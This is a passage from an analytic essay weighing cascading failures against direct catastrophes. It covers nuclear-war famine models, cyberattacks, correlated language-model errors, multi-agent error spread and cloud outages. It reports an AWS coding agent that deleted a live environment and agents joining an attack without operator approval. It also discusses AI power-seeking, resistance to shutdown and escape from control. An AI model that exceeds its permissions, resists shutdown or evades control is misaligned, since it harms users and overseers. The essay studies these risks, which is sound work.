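All the evidence on nuclear war comes from models. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts two groups of modelers. One, led from Rutgers University, estimates that more than 5 billion people could die in a war between the United States and Russia. In its scenario, 360 million people die in the attacks and the rest starve, so the total death toll is about 15 times the toll from the attacks alone. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years. Crops would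 fail, and countries would stop exporting food.

In the group's smallest scenario, a war between India and Pakistan, the weapons kill 27 million people and 255 million more have no food by the end of the second year. The total is about 10 times the direct deaths. But in the same models, enough food remains for everyone if countries share it equally. Nearly all the famine deaths in that scenario therefore result from how governments respond, and a different response would bring the total close to the direct deaths alone.

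The other group, led by Jon Reisner, predicts less soot and a milder outcome. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that researchers largely agree that a lot of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the planet, but not on how much would get there. University scientists have generally expected severe cooling, and scientists at the US weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. A National Academies committee that Congress asked to review the question did not settle it, and warns in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the first detonation to the effects on society. The committee's largest proposed scenario uses 2,000 warheads, compared with 4,400 in the Rutgers group's. The factor of 15 is one possible result of a long chain of assumptions, and it shouldn't carry the same weight as a count of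 actual deaths.

### Money lost after cyberattacks

In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, destructive software that looked like ransomware. It entered through a tax program that most companies in Ukraine used, then spread from Ukrainian subsidiaries into the networks of multinationals. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identifies eight publicly listed companies that it hit, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The direct harm, measured by adding up the costs those eight reported, was $1.8 billion.

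The economists then compared 233 customers of the eight companies with businesses of similar size in the same country and industry that had not bought from any of the eight. The customers' annual profits fell by 1.3% of their assets, about a quarter of the median company's profit. The drop totaled $7.3 billion across all the customers.

Crosignani and colleagues call this a fourfold amplification, meaning that the customers lost four times as much as the companies NotPetya hit. The ratio of total harm to direct harm is therefore about 5. Scaling the customers' losses by the published standard error gives a range of about 1.4 to 9 for this ratio. The line between direct and later harm is also unclear. The food company Mondelez reported $180 million in costs, of which $84 million went on investigating the attack and restoring its networks, and most of the rest was lost sales. If only repair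 costs counted as direct, the ratio would be higher.

The losses reached the eight companies' direct customers, but Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the companies' own suppliers or on their customers' customers. Customers with one to four suppliers in the affected industry lost 2.9% of assets, while those with five or more, and so more substitutes, had no measurable loss. Customers also avoided cutting jobs or investment by running down their cash and drawing on bank credit lines at higher interest rates. The same economists point out in *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, that NotPetya had not hit the banks. If it had, that credit might not have been available.

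The 2025 cyber attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) had a lower factor. It stopped production for five weeks from 1 September, according to MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025). The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates cyber incidents, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and affected more than 5,000 organizations. JLR would bear over half of that cost, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* (2025), so the factor is below 2. The estimate comes from a model and was made months before JLR expected to recover fully.

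The attackers hit only JLR, and the rest of the losses came through its suppliers and dealerships, so this was a cascade. Unlike NotPetya, it spread to suppliers, which lost business, probably because a company that makes parts for one carmaker cannot quickly sell them to another. In late September the UK government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR to keep money flowing to those suppliers.

### Money lost after Katrina and the subprime crisis

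*An adaptive regional input-output model* (Hallegatte, 2008) simulates Louisiana's economy after Katrina. The model starts from tables of what each industry buys from the others and limits how much each can produce. Total losses in the simulation were $149 billion, 1.4 times the direct losses of $107 billion.

The ratio of total to direct losses grows with the size of the disaster. In the model, total losses start to rise disproportionately once direct losses pass $50 billion. As direct losses rise from $107 billion to $200 billion, later losses rise from $42 billion to $200 billion, which makes the total twice the direct loss. The results depend most on how far builders can increase their output and how quickly businesses adapt. When there is more damage than builders can repair, factories and shops stay shut for longer and lose more income.

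Factors from one disaster transfer poorly to another of the same size. Hallegatte's *The Indirect Cost of Natural Disasters* explains that idle workers and equipment elsewhere in the economy can reduce the later losses, while broken supply chains increase them. *Quantifying Global Cyclone Losses* (2026) adds that similar direct damage can lead to very different total losses, depending on which industries a storm hits and how central they are to supply chains.

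Measured in money, the 2008 financial crisis has the highest ratio of later harm to initial harm, at about 20. In 2009 Olivier Blanchard, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, compared estimated losses of about $250 billion on American subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit) with an expected loss of about $4.7 trillion in world output.

This comparison is loose because it compares a fall in the value of loans with a loss of production, and it attributes the whole recession to the mortgages. The banks' heavy borrowing probably mattered more in 2008 than the size of the first loss, because it left them unable to absorb even modest losses. In the dot-com crash of 2000 to 2002, US technology shares lost about $5 trillion in value, 20 times the subprime figure, but the recession around that time was mild. Most of those losses fell on investors who had not borrowed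 to buy the shares.

### An outage that stayed contained

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies had direct losses of $5.4 billion. The incident was a common-cause failure, and most of the organizations it hit recovered within days without bringing down others.

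Quick repair helped limit the harm from the CrowdStrike outage. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, so computers that came online later never received it. Technicians could fix a crashed machine by deleting one file, although they often had to do it by hand. Unlike NotPetya, the fault could not spread from one computer to another. It crashed less than 1% of all Windows computers, so most businesses could keep working and many customers could go elsewhere.

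Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. Other US airlines had received the same faulty update but were mostly back to normal within two or three days. Delta's losses grew because its crew-scheduling software fell so far behind that it could not recover quickly.

| Event | Direct harm | Total harm | Factor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average US tropical cyclone, over 14 years | 24 deaths | 7,170–11,430 deaths | 300–480 | statistical estimate from death records |
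| Hurricane Katrina, first two months | 1,170 deaths | 1,491 deaths | 1.3 | statistical estimate from death records |
| Hurricane Irma, first two months | 97 deaths | about 1,200 deaths | 12 | statistical estimate from death records |
| Hurricane Andrew in Florida, first two months | 44 deaths | 40 deaths | 0.9 | statistical estimate from death records |
| US–Russia nuclear war | 360 million deaths | over 5 billion deaths | about 15 | model, disputed |
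| NotPetya | $1.8 billion | $9.1 billion | 5 | company reports and statistical estimate |
| Jaguar Land Rover attack | over half the total | £1.9 billion | under 2 | model |
| Hurricane Katrina, Louisiana's economy | $107 billion | $149 billion | 1.4 | model |
| Subprime crisis | $250 billion | about $5 trillion | about 20 | early estimate and forecast |

### The selection problem

Economists study NotPetya and the subprime crisis because the harm from them spread. Crosignani and colleagues studied NotPetya, which they call the most damaging cyberattack in history, and they note that most cyberattacks do not disrupt the victim's operations. Their blog post describes ransomware attacks as frequent but isolated. Averaging the factors of famous disasters will therefore overstate how much a typical failure spreads.

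For expected harm, though, the typical failure is not the right measure either. The useful figure pools all events, large and small:

$$A = \frac{\sum_i T_i}{\sum_i D_i}$$

Here $D_i$ is the direct harm from event $i$ and $T_i$ is its total harm. Suppose 100 cyberattacks each do $10 million of direct damage, and one of them causes another $40 million of losses elsewhere. That attack has a factor of 5, but the pooled factor is only 1.04. If the attack that spreads is also much larger than the others, with $1 billion of direct damage and $4 billion afterward, the pooled factor is about 3, even though the other 99 attacks caused no further losses. Pooling also includes events such as the Synnovis attack, whose own factor in deaths is undefined.

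Few data sets include the failures that stayed local. One that does is the record of line outages that Dobson and Carreras studied, where the factor, counted in outages, was about 1.4. Young and Hsiang also included every storm that reached the coast, whether or not anyone remembers it, so a focus on famous storms can't explain their result, though it may have other faults.

Parks and colleagues started with every named storm from 1988 to 2019, but their headline totals are still selective. They count deaths only in the counties and years where an increase was almost certain, which was 21% of cases for storms below hurricane strength. In another 28% of those cases, deaths had almost certainly not risen, and leaving these out makes the combined toll look larger than it was. The estimates for single storms don't seem to have been filtered this way, because several have uncertainty ranges that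 extend below zero.

No similar record exists for cyberattacks. US rules require listed companies, but not private ones, to disclose serious incidents, and a customer may never learn that an attack delayed a delivery. These gaps can hide secondary harm. Official figures for storms left out nearly all the deaths that Young and Hsiang later attributed to them, and nobody has looked for delayed deaths after most cyberattacks. Cascade sizes are also heavy-tailed, so a short record probably misses the largest cascade. The typical cyberattack therefore has a factor close to 1, but the pooled factor depends on a few very large events and could be much higher.

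### What carries over to AI

A manufacturer that loses a supplier to a cyberattack is in the same position whether a person or an AI agent broke in. The factors for NotPetya and Jaguar Land Rover are therefore a reasonable guide to the money lost in an AI-assisted attack on a single company, as are the things that limited the damage, such as spare suppliers, cash reserves and quick repairs.

Those defenses worked because most of the economy was still running. Competitors of NotPetya's victims could take new orders, and banks could lend to the victims' customers. An attack that disabled every supplier in an industry, or the banks as well, would remove those options, and the measured factors would be too low for such an attack.

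The disasters with measured factors also stopped by themselves or had a known repair. A storm passes, and CrowdStrike was trying to fix its own mistake. An AI system that had escaped human control might keep attacking while people tried to recover, or attack the recovery effort. The measured cases don't help much in estimating how much harm that would add.

The factor for deaths, meaning total deaths divided by direct deaths, has a ceiling because a catastrophe cannot kill more people than are alive. If it directly kills a share $d$ of them, the factor cannot exceed $1/d$. In the US–Russia scenario, the attacks kill about 5% of the modeled population, which limits the factor to about 19. A pathogen that directly killed half of humanity could have a factor of at most 2, and one that directly killed everyone would have a factor of exactly 1. The very high factors found for hurricanes therefore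 cannot apply to the largest direct catastrophes.

The effect of these results on the comparison depends on whether harm is classified by stage or by trigger. If it is classified by stage, most of the deaths in the hurricane and nuclear estimates are secondary. If it is classified by trigger, the famine after a nuclear war counts as harm from a direct catastrophe, because the war was already one. The choice matters more for larger disasters, since later losses in Hallegatte's model grow faster than direct ones as a disaster gets larger. A high amplification factor can therefore increase the expected harm from direct catastrophes as well as from cascades.

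Under the trigger rule, the case for cascades depends on how often a modest failure grows into a catastrophe, which an amplification factor does not measure. Multiplying NotPetya's direct cost by 5 gives about $9 billion, a serious loss but a tiny fraction of the world economy. Only the subprime crisis began with a loss that the world economy could have absorbed and ended in a global recession. A single case is not enough to estimate a rate, especially when it had several causes and its amplification factor is disputed.

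## Does AI make systems fail together or one after another?

The attack on Synnovis led to a common-cause failure and then a cascade, and AI could contribute to both. Organizations that rely on the same AI model or cloud provider can all fail at once. An AI agent can also pass a mistake to another agent, which then builds on it. Researchers have measured both effects in experiments, and the evidence that systems fail together is stronger. The large outages of 2025 and 2026 mostly had ordinary causes, and one took ChatGPT offline.

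### Why it matters that failures coincide

Sharing a component can make systems fail together, but it does not in itself change the expected number of failures. Suppose 100 hospitals each depend on an AI system that has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the systems fail independently, an average of one fails per day. If all 100 hospitals use the same model, and it fails on 1% of days, the average is still one per day, but all 100 systems fail at once.

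The expected harm does change, because backups run out. Suppose the hospitals that are still working can take patients from up to ten others. If hospitals failed independently, more than ten would fail on the same day less than once in 100 million days. If they shared a model, that would happen three or four times a year.

Some cascades start only after a large initial failure, which the loss of a shared component can also cause. In the coupled networks that Buldyrev and colleagues modeled, with four links per node, about 39% of one network had to fail before both collapsed. Losing a cloud provider that 40% of a large network relied on would remove that much at once, which independent faults would almost never do.

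Sharing a cloud provider also has an advantage. A large provider may fail much less often than a hospital's own servers, so the choice may be between frequent small failures and rare large ones.

### How often models make the same mistake

Organizations can fail together even if they buy from different AI developers, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

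Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. If that pattern continues, models will share a larger part of their remaining mistakes as they improve. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between one model from Google and one from the company Writer, yet the two gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a customer who used one to check the other would have caught almost none of these errors.

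The chance figure holds only if all wrong answers are equally tempting, so some of this agreement may come from the questions, just as people fall for the same trick questions. But Kim and colleagues cite a study in which Wenger and Kenett did compare models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' responses resembled each other much more than people's did.

The same pattern appeared in other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. That result is less striking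 than it looks, because two ideal forecasters who both gave an event a 30% chance would also be wrong by the same amount, whatever happened.

Correlation makes a panel of checkers much weaker than its size suggests. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent judges they are worth is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one item.

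Even these correlations can understate the chance that every model fails at once, because they describe only pairs. If three models each miss half the questions, and every pair misses a quarter of them together, all three could fail together on a quarter of the questions or on none. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 math problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation from the pairs predicted 2.3%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and a few of the cases could be errors in the answer key. But if the gap is real, someone who relies on several AI backups will underestimate how often they all fail.

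Shared errors can also exclude the same people everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been random and independent. Part of that gap is reasonable, since a poorly qualified applicant should rank low with every employer.

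### Does it help to use different suppliers?

Using models from different developers sounds like the obvious remedy, but it helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that check the same claims. The share of false claims that both accept is

$$F = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

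Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, 4% of false claims would get past both models. At a correlation of 0.36, the average for two models from the same family, 9.8% would. At 0.26, the average for models from different families, 8.2% would. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces the share to 4.2%, which is almost as much of an improvement as removing the correlation.

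The measured benefit was even smaller. In tests of 15 models on five data sets, using models from different families instead of the same family reduced $F$ from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the same change raised $F$ from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Knowing who developed a model may not help much in predicting its mistakes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, and those from the same family did not make clearly more similar errors than the others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to measure diversity directly by compressing pairs of responses from 38 models, as a computer compresses a file. Two responses that share a lot of structure take up less space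 when compressed together than separately. Groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups, which is a useful gain but leaves most of the shared errors in place.

### Financial markets

Trading programs can set off a cascade without sharing a model. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share indexes, already down, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly. US regulators later traced the fall to a program selling $4.1 billion of stock index futures in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs bought the futures and resold them to each other, which increased the volume, so the first program sold faster. The fall stopped after the exchange automatically paused futures trading for five seconds.

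In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) analyze what could happen if financial companies handed decisions to many AI agents built on one model. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. They separate contagion, in which one agent's failure spreads to others, from a shared shock that hits every agent directly.

Contagion has a percolation threshold, a critical point like those in the network models, beyond which an outbreak can reach a large part of the fleet of agents. Cutting links between groups of agents, called segmentation, can keep the fleet below this threshold, but it doesn't protect against a shared shock. If 1,000 trading agents are split into ten groups of 100 with no links between the groups, malicious software that starts in one agent and spreads to others can reach at most 100 of them. A bad update to the model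 they all use reaches all 1,000.

Adding agents doesn't reduce the proportional loss from a shared shock. Nagaraj and Lee measure this loss by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. If a model shared by every agent fails on 1% of days and brings them all down, the average loss over the worst 1% of days is the entire fleet, whether it has ten agents or a million.

Nagaraj and Lee also describe other ways the fleet could fail together. Agents may defer to each other more under stress, which would make their behavior more correlated even without a shared fault. A compromised agent could persuade others to do something harmful, so cutting the technical links might not contain it. And if one attack works against every agent, an attacker gains more from a larger fleet for the same effort.

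Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the shared risk, and that regulators should limit dependence on any single AI model in advance. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has also warned about such dependence. Nagaraj and Lee's conclusion follows largely from their assumptions, though. They assume that one fault always hits every agent and that nobody can intercept an irreversible action, which leaves little for monitoring to do. The numbers in the monograph are illustrative, so it does not estimate how likely such a failure is.

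### When one agent builds on another's mistake

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes three ways for groups of AI agents to fail: miscoordination, conflict, and collusion. The risk factors it lists include network effects, through which a small change in one agent can spread to many others, and feedback loops, in which agents keep reacting to each other. Later experiments have tested how often mistakes grow as agents pass them on.

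In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had agents take turns revising an answer. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, on ten subjects including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and everything the earlier agents had written. They split each answer into single factual claims and scored the answer from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning that its claims had less support.

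The average error score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in chains of two agents and from 0.422 to 0.272 in chains of three. When a claim passed from one agent to the next, the receiving agent corrected or weakened it in 54.6% of cases and made it worse in 7.3%. In another 15.2%, it deleted or overcorrected the claim, which can turn a true statement into a false one. Factual accuracy therefore fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769, even though unsupported claims became rarer.

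The improvement is hard to interpret because the published averages imply that the models always ran in the same order, with GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. The final score could be lower because Llama makes fewer unsupported claims, not because it corrected anything. A single model that revised its own answer scored 0.371, compared with 0.418 for one that answered only once, which is some sign of real correction.

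More agents would not necessarily remove all the errors. Jamshidi and colleagues describe a simple model in which each agent keeps a share $\alpha$ of the previous error and adds a fixed amount $\delta$ of its own. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the error in a long chain settles at

$$h = \frac{\delta}{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.1$, it settles at 0.25. Old mistakes fade, but new ones replace them.

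In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes in teams of AI agents. They built the teams from three models in Alibaba's Qwen family and gave them questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The teams worked in six arrangements: in sequence, in parallel with a vote, as a debate, in a hierarchy, with a feedback loop, and in a mesh of connected agents.

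A planted factual error reduced accuracy far more when every agent received it than when only one did. Accuracy fell by an average of about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model, when one agent received the error, and by 16 to 27 points when all of them did. In the worst case described, a mesh built from one of the smaller models, accuracy dropped from 38% to 8%. The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but its teams lost 21 to 33 points when every agent received the same one.

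This is the most direct experimental comparison between a local failure that has to spread and one with a common cause. The comparison isn't quite fair, because giving the error to every agent also puts more false information into the system. But the result fits the rest of the evidence, which shows that agents often catch another agent's mistake if their own information is sound, and have much less to check it against if they all start from the same false premise.

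Yu and colleagues also developed a method, REPA, for predicting how far an error will travel. They ran each question with and without a planted error, and measured how much each agent's output changed when its input did. Those measurements give a matrix $W$, whose entries are the strength of each agent's influence on the next. The influence along paths of every length then adds up to

$$I + W + W^2 + \dots + W^L$$

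Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for the starting point, and $L$ is the number of steps in the longest path through the team. The sum has the same form as the branching model's $1 + R + R^2 + \dots$, but it uses a separate influence for each pair of agents instead of a single average $R$.

REPA's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the observed effects, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that skipped the intermediate steps. REPA therefore usually identifies which set-ups will spread errors most. It was only slightly better at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method. In a separate test on ten subjects, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

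Both experiments used AI models as judges. Yu and colleagues compared their judge with models from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that they agreed on factual errors. But models often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement with people would be.

Wrong answers in these experiments cause no damage, but *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI in critical infrastructure, describes how a similar error could affect a power grid. In its hypothetical case, a grid operator uses an AI assistant that looks up technical documents. An attacker alters one of the documents, so the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. A tired engineer accepts the recommendation, which puts more stress on neighboring systems. Other automated tools reuse the same false information while people are trying to find the fault. If many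 operators bought the assistant from the same vendor, one altered document could start this sequence in several places at once.

### Outages in 2025 and 2026

The documented outages that an AI tool helped cause are small. In December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let the company's AI coding tool Kiro make changes to a live system. Kiro's response was to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a Financial Times story that Reuters summarized, and customers could not use the system for 13 hours. Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. It blames an engineer's misconfigured access permissions and says the incident affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions.

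The two accounts differ mainly over which step to call the cause. The Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, reports that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. An AI system took the damaging step, and weak controls allowed it to.

According to The Decoder, the same newspaper reported another incident, this one involving a different coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon replied that the incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. After later problems on its shopping site, Amazon said that AI tools had played a part in only one recent incident and had not caused it. But it acknowledged that its systems had let an engineer's error spread further than it should have.

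Small failures like these may be common. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, describes a report in which four in five organizations had suffered outages because of AI-written code. This figure doesn't measure how far the outages spread, and a brief fault in an internal tool may count the same as a national outage.

The largest outages are stronger evidence that AI depends on shared infrastructure than that AI causes it to fail. An AWS failure in October 2025 took ChatGPT offline along with many other apps and websites. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) also lists failures of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A model service failure can interrupt every product that depends on it, except those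 that can switch to another model. Switching may not help if both models run on the same cloud.

The most widespread of these outages began at Microsoft on 12 November 2026. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to a hidden software defect that appeared only when three conditions coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the email gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Some servers stopped responding, and the system automatically sent their traffic elsewhere. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports that the load overwhelmed servers as they were recovering. Motter and Lai modeled this overload process.

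Estimates of the outage's reach vary a lot. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that 450 million users lost access to their email, while Haranas puts the number at "hundreds of thousands of users, if not more". OpenAI and Anthropic were among the affected customers, but losing office software does not mean that their AI models went down.

| Outage | Role of AI | How far it spread |
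|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | AI service depended on it | ChatGPT and many other apps and websites, for 15 hours |
| AWS cost tool, December 2025 | AI tool made the change; Amazon blames access permissions | one service in one region, for 13 hours |
| Google Cloud in London, October 2026 | none reported; the power failed | banks, courts, hospitals and thousands of businesses, for about six hours |
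| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | no direct role shown | 74 countries, for about a day |
| US air traffic network, November 2026 | no direct role shown | more than 12,000 canceled flights |

The figure of 74 countries comes from Constantin (2026), *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. A router fault triggered the air traffic failure, which came the day after Microsoft's outage. United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase had problems within days, which led some people to suspect a coordinated attack or a rogue AI. US officials ruled out cyberattacks.

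AI may have contributed indirectly. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that companies were patching security flaws "on much larger scale" than before, and Deutscher links that to AI models that have found thousands of flaws. Engineers who have to install more patches in less time make more mistakes. But the software engineer Liz Fong-Jones told Walker that the outages were ordinary cascading failures with little in common. The published causes fit her view better, because none involves a flaw that AI found or code that AI wrote. The tracking site Downdetector did receive its most US problem reports in a year that week, but the previous 30 days had only three major outages, compared with a typical five.

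### Could AI stop failures from spreading?

AI might also make cascades smaller. It can search for faults continuously, and it can write repairs and redirect traffic faster than people can. In the branching model, cutting $R$ from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the expected number of failures, from ten to five, so even modestly better containment could prevent a lot of harm. When AI finds security flaws and engineers fix them, organizations also have fewer weaknesses in common.

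Experiments offer some support for better containment, but only within teams of AI agents. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent, the REPA method identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that looked only for the agent whose behavior had changed most. In another test, they disabled agents in six teams and allowed one repair per team. Repairing the agent that REPA chose raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the undamaged teams' 32%.

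A fast automated response helps only if it is the right one. Microsoft's system moved traffic automatically and overloaded servers that were still working. In the flash crash, trading programs reacted to each other within fractions of a second, until a simple rule stopped the fall by making them all wait. An AI model that reviews another model's repair may also miss a flaw because both models make the same errors.

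It is difficult to tell from outage records whether AI causes or prevents more failures, because faults that AI systems catch early usually produce no outage to report. The records could therefore make AI look more harmful than it is, just as studies of famous disasters overstate how much a typical failure spreads.

### What is measured, seen and modeled

The evidence is strongest for correlated errors, which several research groups have found in dozens of models and in tasks as different as law, math and forecasting. Fewer and narrower experiments on agents suggest that a mistake from one agent usually fades, but that the same mistake given to all of them does much more damage. Neither result gives a value of $R$ for hospitals or banks, because no patients or creditors depended on the answers in these tests.

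In deployment, failures at a single cloud provider have repeatedly disrupted many organizations at once, including an AI company. AI tools have been involved in a few contained outages, though the cause is disputed. There are also some signs of AI agents misbehaving together. Tieman and Markou cite a 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face in which hundreds of agents took part without any operator's approval and few refused. But none of the outages described here began with a mistake that spread from one AI system to the next, or with different models making the same error.

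The larger scenarios, such as a financial crisis from a shared model or a blackout from an AI assistant's bad advice, exist only in models and hypothetical cases. How much they add to expected harm depends heavily on the share of essential services that would stop if one widely used AI model or cloud provider failed, and nobody has published that figure. Other organizations can probably cover the loss if the share is 1%, but at 40% a single fault could cause the kind of first shock that collapsed the coupled networks.

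## Why might direct catastrophe account for most of the expected harm?

No AI system has caused a catastrophe, either directly or through a cascade. People who expect direct catastrophes to account for most of the harm argue that such an event could be enormous, that a person or an AI system might be directing it, and that it would leave little time to respond. Tests and security incidents from late 2025 and 2026 show that AI systems have some of the abilities needed to cause such an event, but they provide much less evidence about whether any person or AI system would use those abilities that way.

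### A single decisive event

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes what she calls the conventional view, that the existential risk from very advanced AI is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. To illustrate this view, she quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events".

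The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known example in 2003. He imagined an AI system far more intelligent than any person, with the sole goal of making paperclips. The system would have reason to kill people even without hating them, because they might switch it off and it could turn their bodies into paperclips. The example depends on two claims. The *orthogonality thesis* is that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources.

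Joseph Carlsmith broke a similar argument into steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He estimated how likely each step was by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
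| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth using | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

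Ord's definition and Carlsmith's chain both allow for a gradual catastrophe as well as a sudden one. Ord describes the moment when humanity loses its prospects, which could come at the end of a long decline. In Carlsmith's fifth step, people could lose power in a day or over decades.

### The size of the loss

Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an event that kills a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The expected toll is 800,000 deaths a year. Cascades that each killed 10,000 people would have to happen 80 times a year to match that, and no known cyberattack has killed anywhere near 10,000.

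The difference grows if the sum includes people not yet born. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was bigger.

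Bostrom put a number on this in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for about 100 years, the number of future lives is

$$\frac{10^9 \times 10^9}{100} = 10^{16}$$

That is more than a million times the number of people alive today. Evidence about AI cannot settle whether to count these possible people, which is an ethical question. But anyone who defines existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential, as Ord does, may already be counting them. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests that on the best understanding of "potential", Ord's definition is equivalent in theory to one based on expected value.

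Size alone does not favor the direct route, however. It favors the worst outcomes, whatever causes them. If an accumulation of smaller harms could also end in extinction, the loss $V$ would be the same, and it would cancel out of the comparison:

$$\frac{p_d V}{p_a V} = \frac{p_d}{p_a}$$

Here $p_d$ is the probability of extinction through a direct event and $p_a$ is the probability of extinction through accumulation. A large $V$ is a good reason to worry more about extinction than about ransomware. Defenders of the view that extinction is more likely to come from a direct event need the arguments from purpose and speed to support it.

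### Purpose

An accidental cascade stops when it runs out of vulnerable parts, but an attacker can look for more, wait until reserves are low, or attack the people doing repairs. In the power grid simulation by Hines and colleagues, attacks on well-chosen nodes caused much larger blackouts than random failures. If Qilin had wanted to kill patients, it could also have tried to attack the blood service once stocks had fallen.

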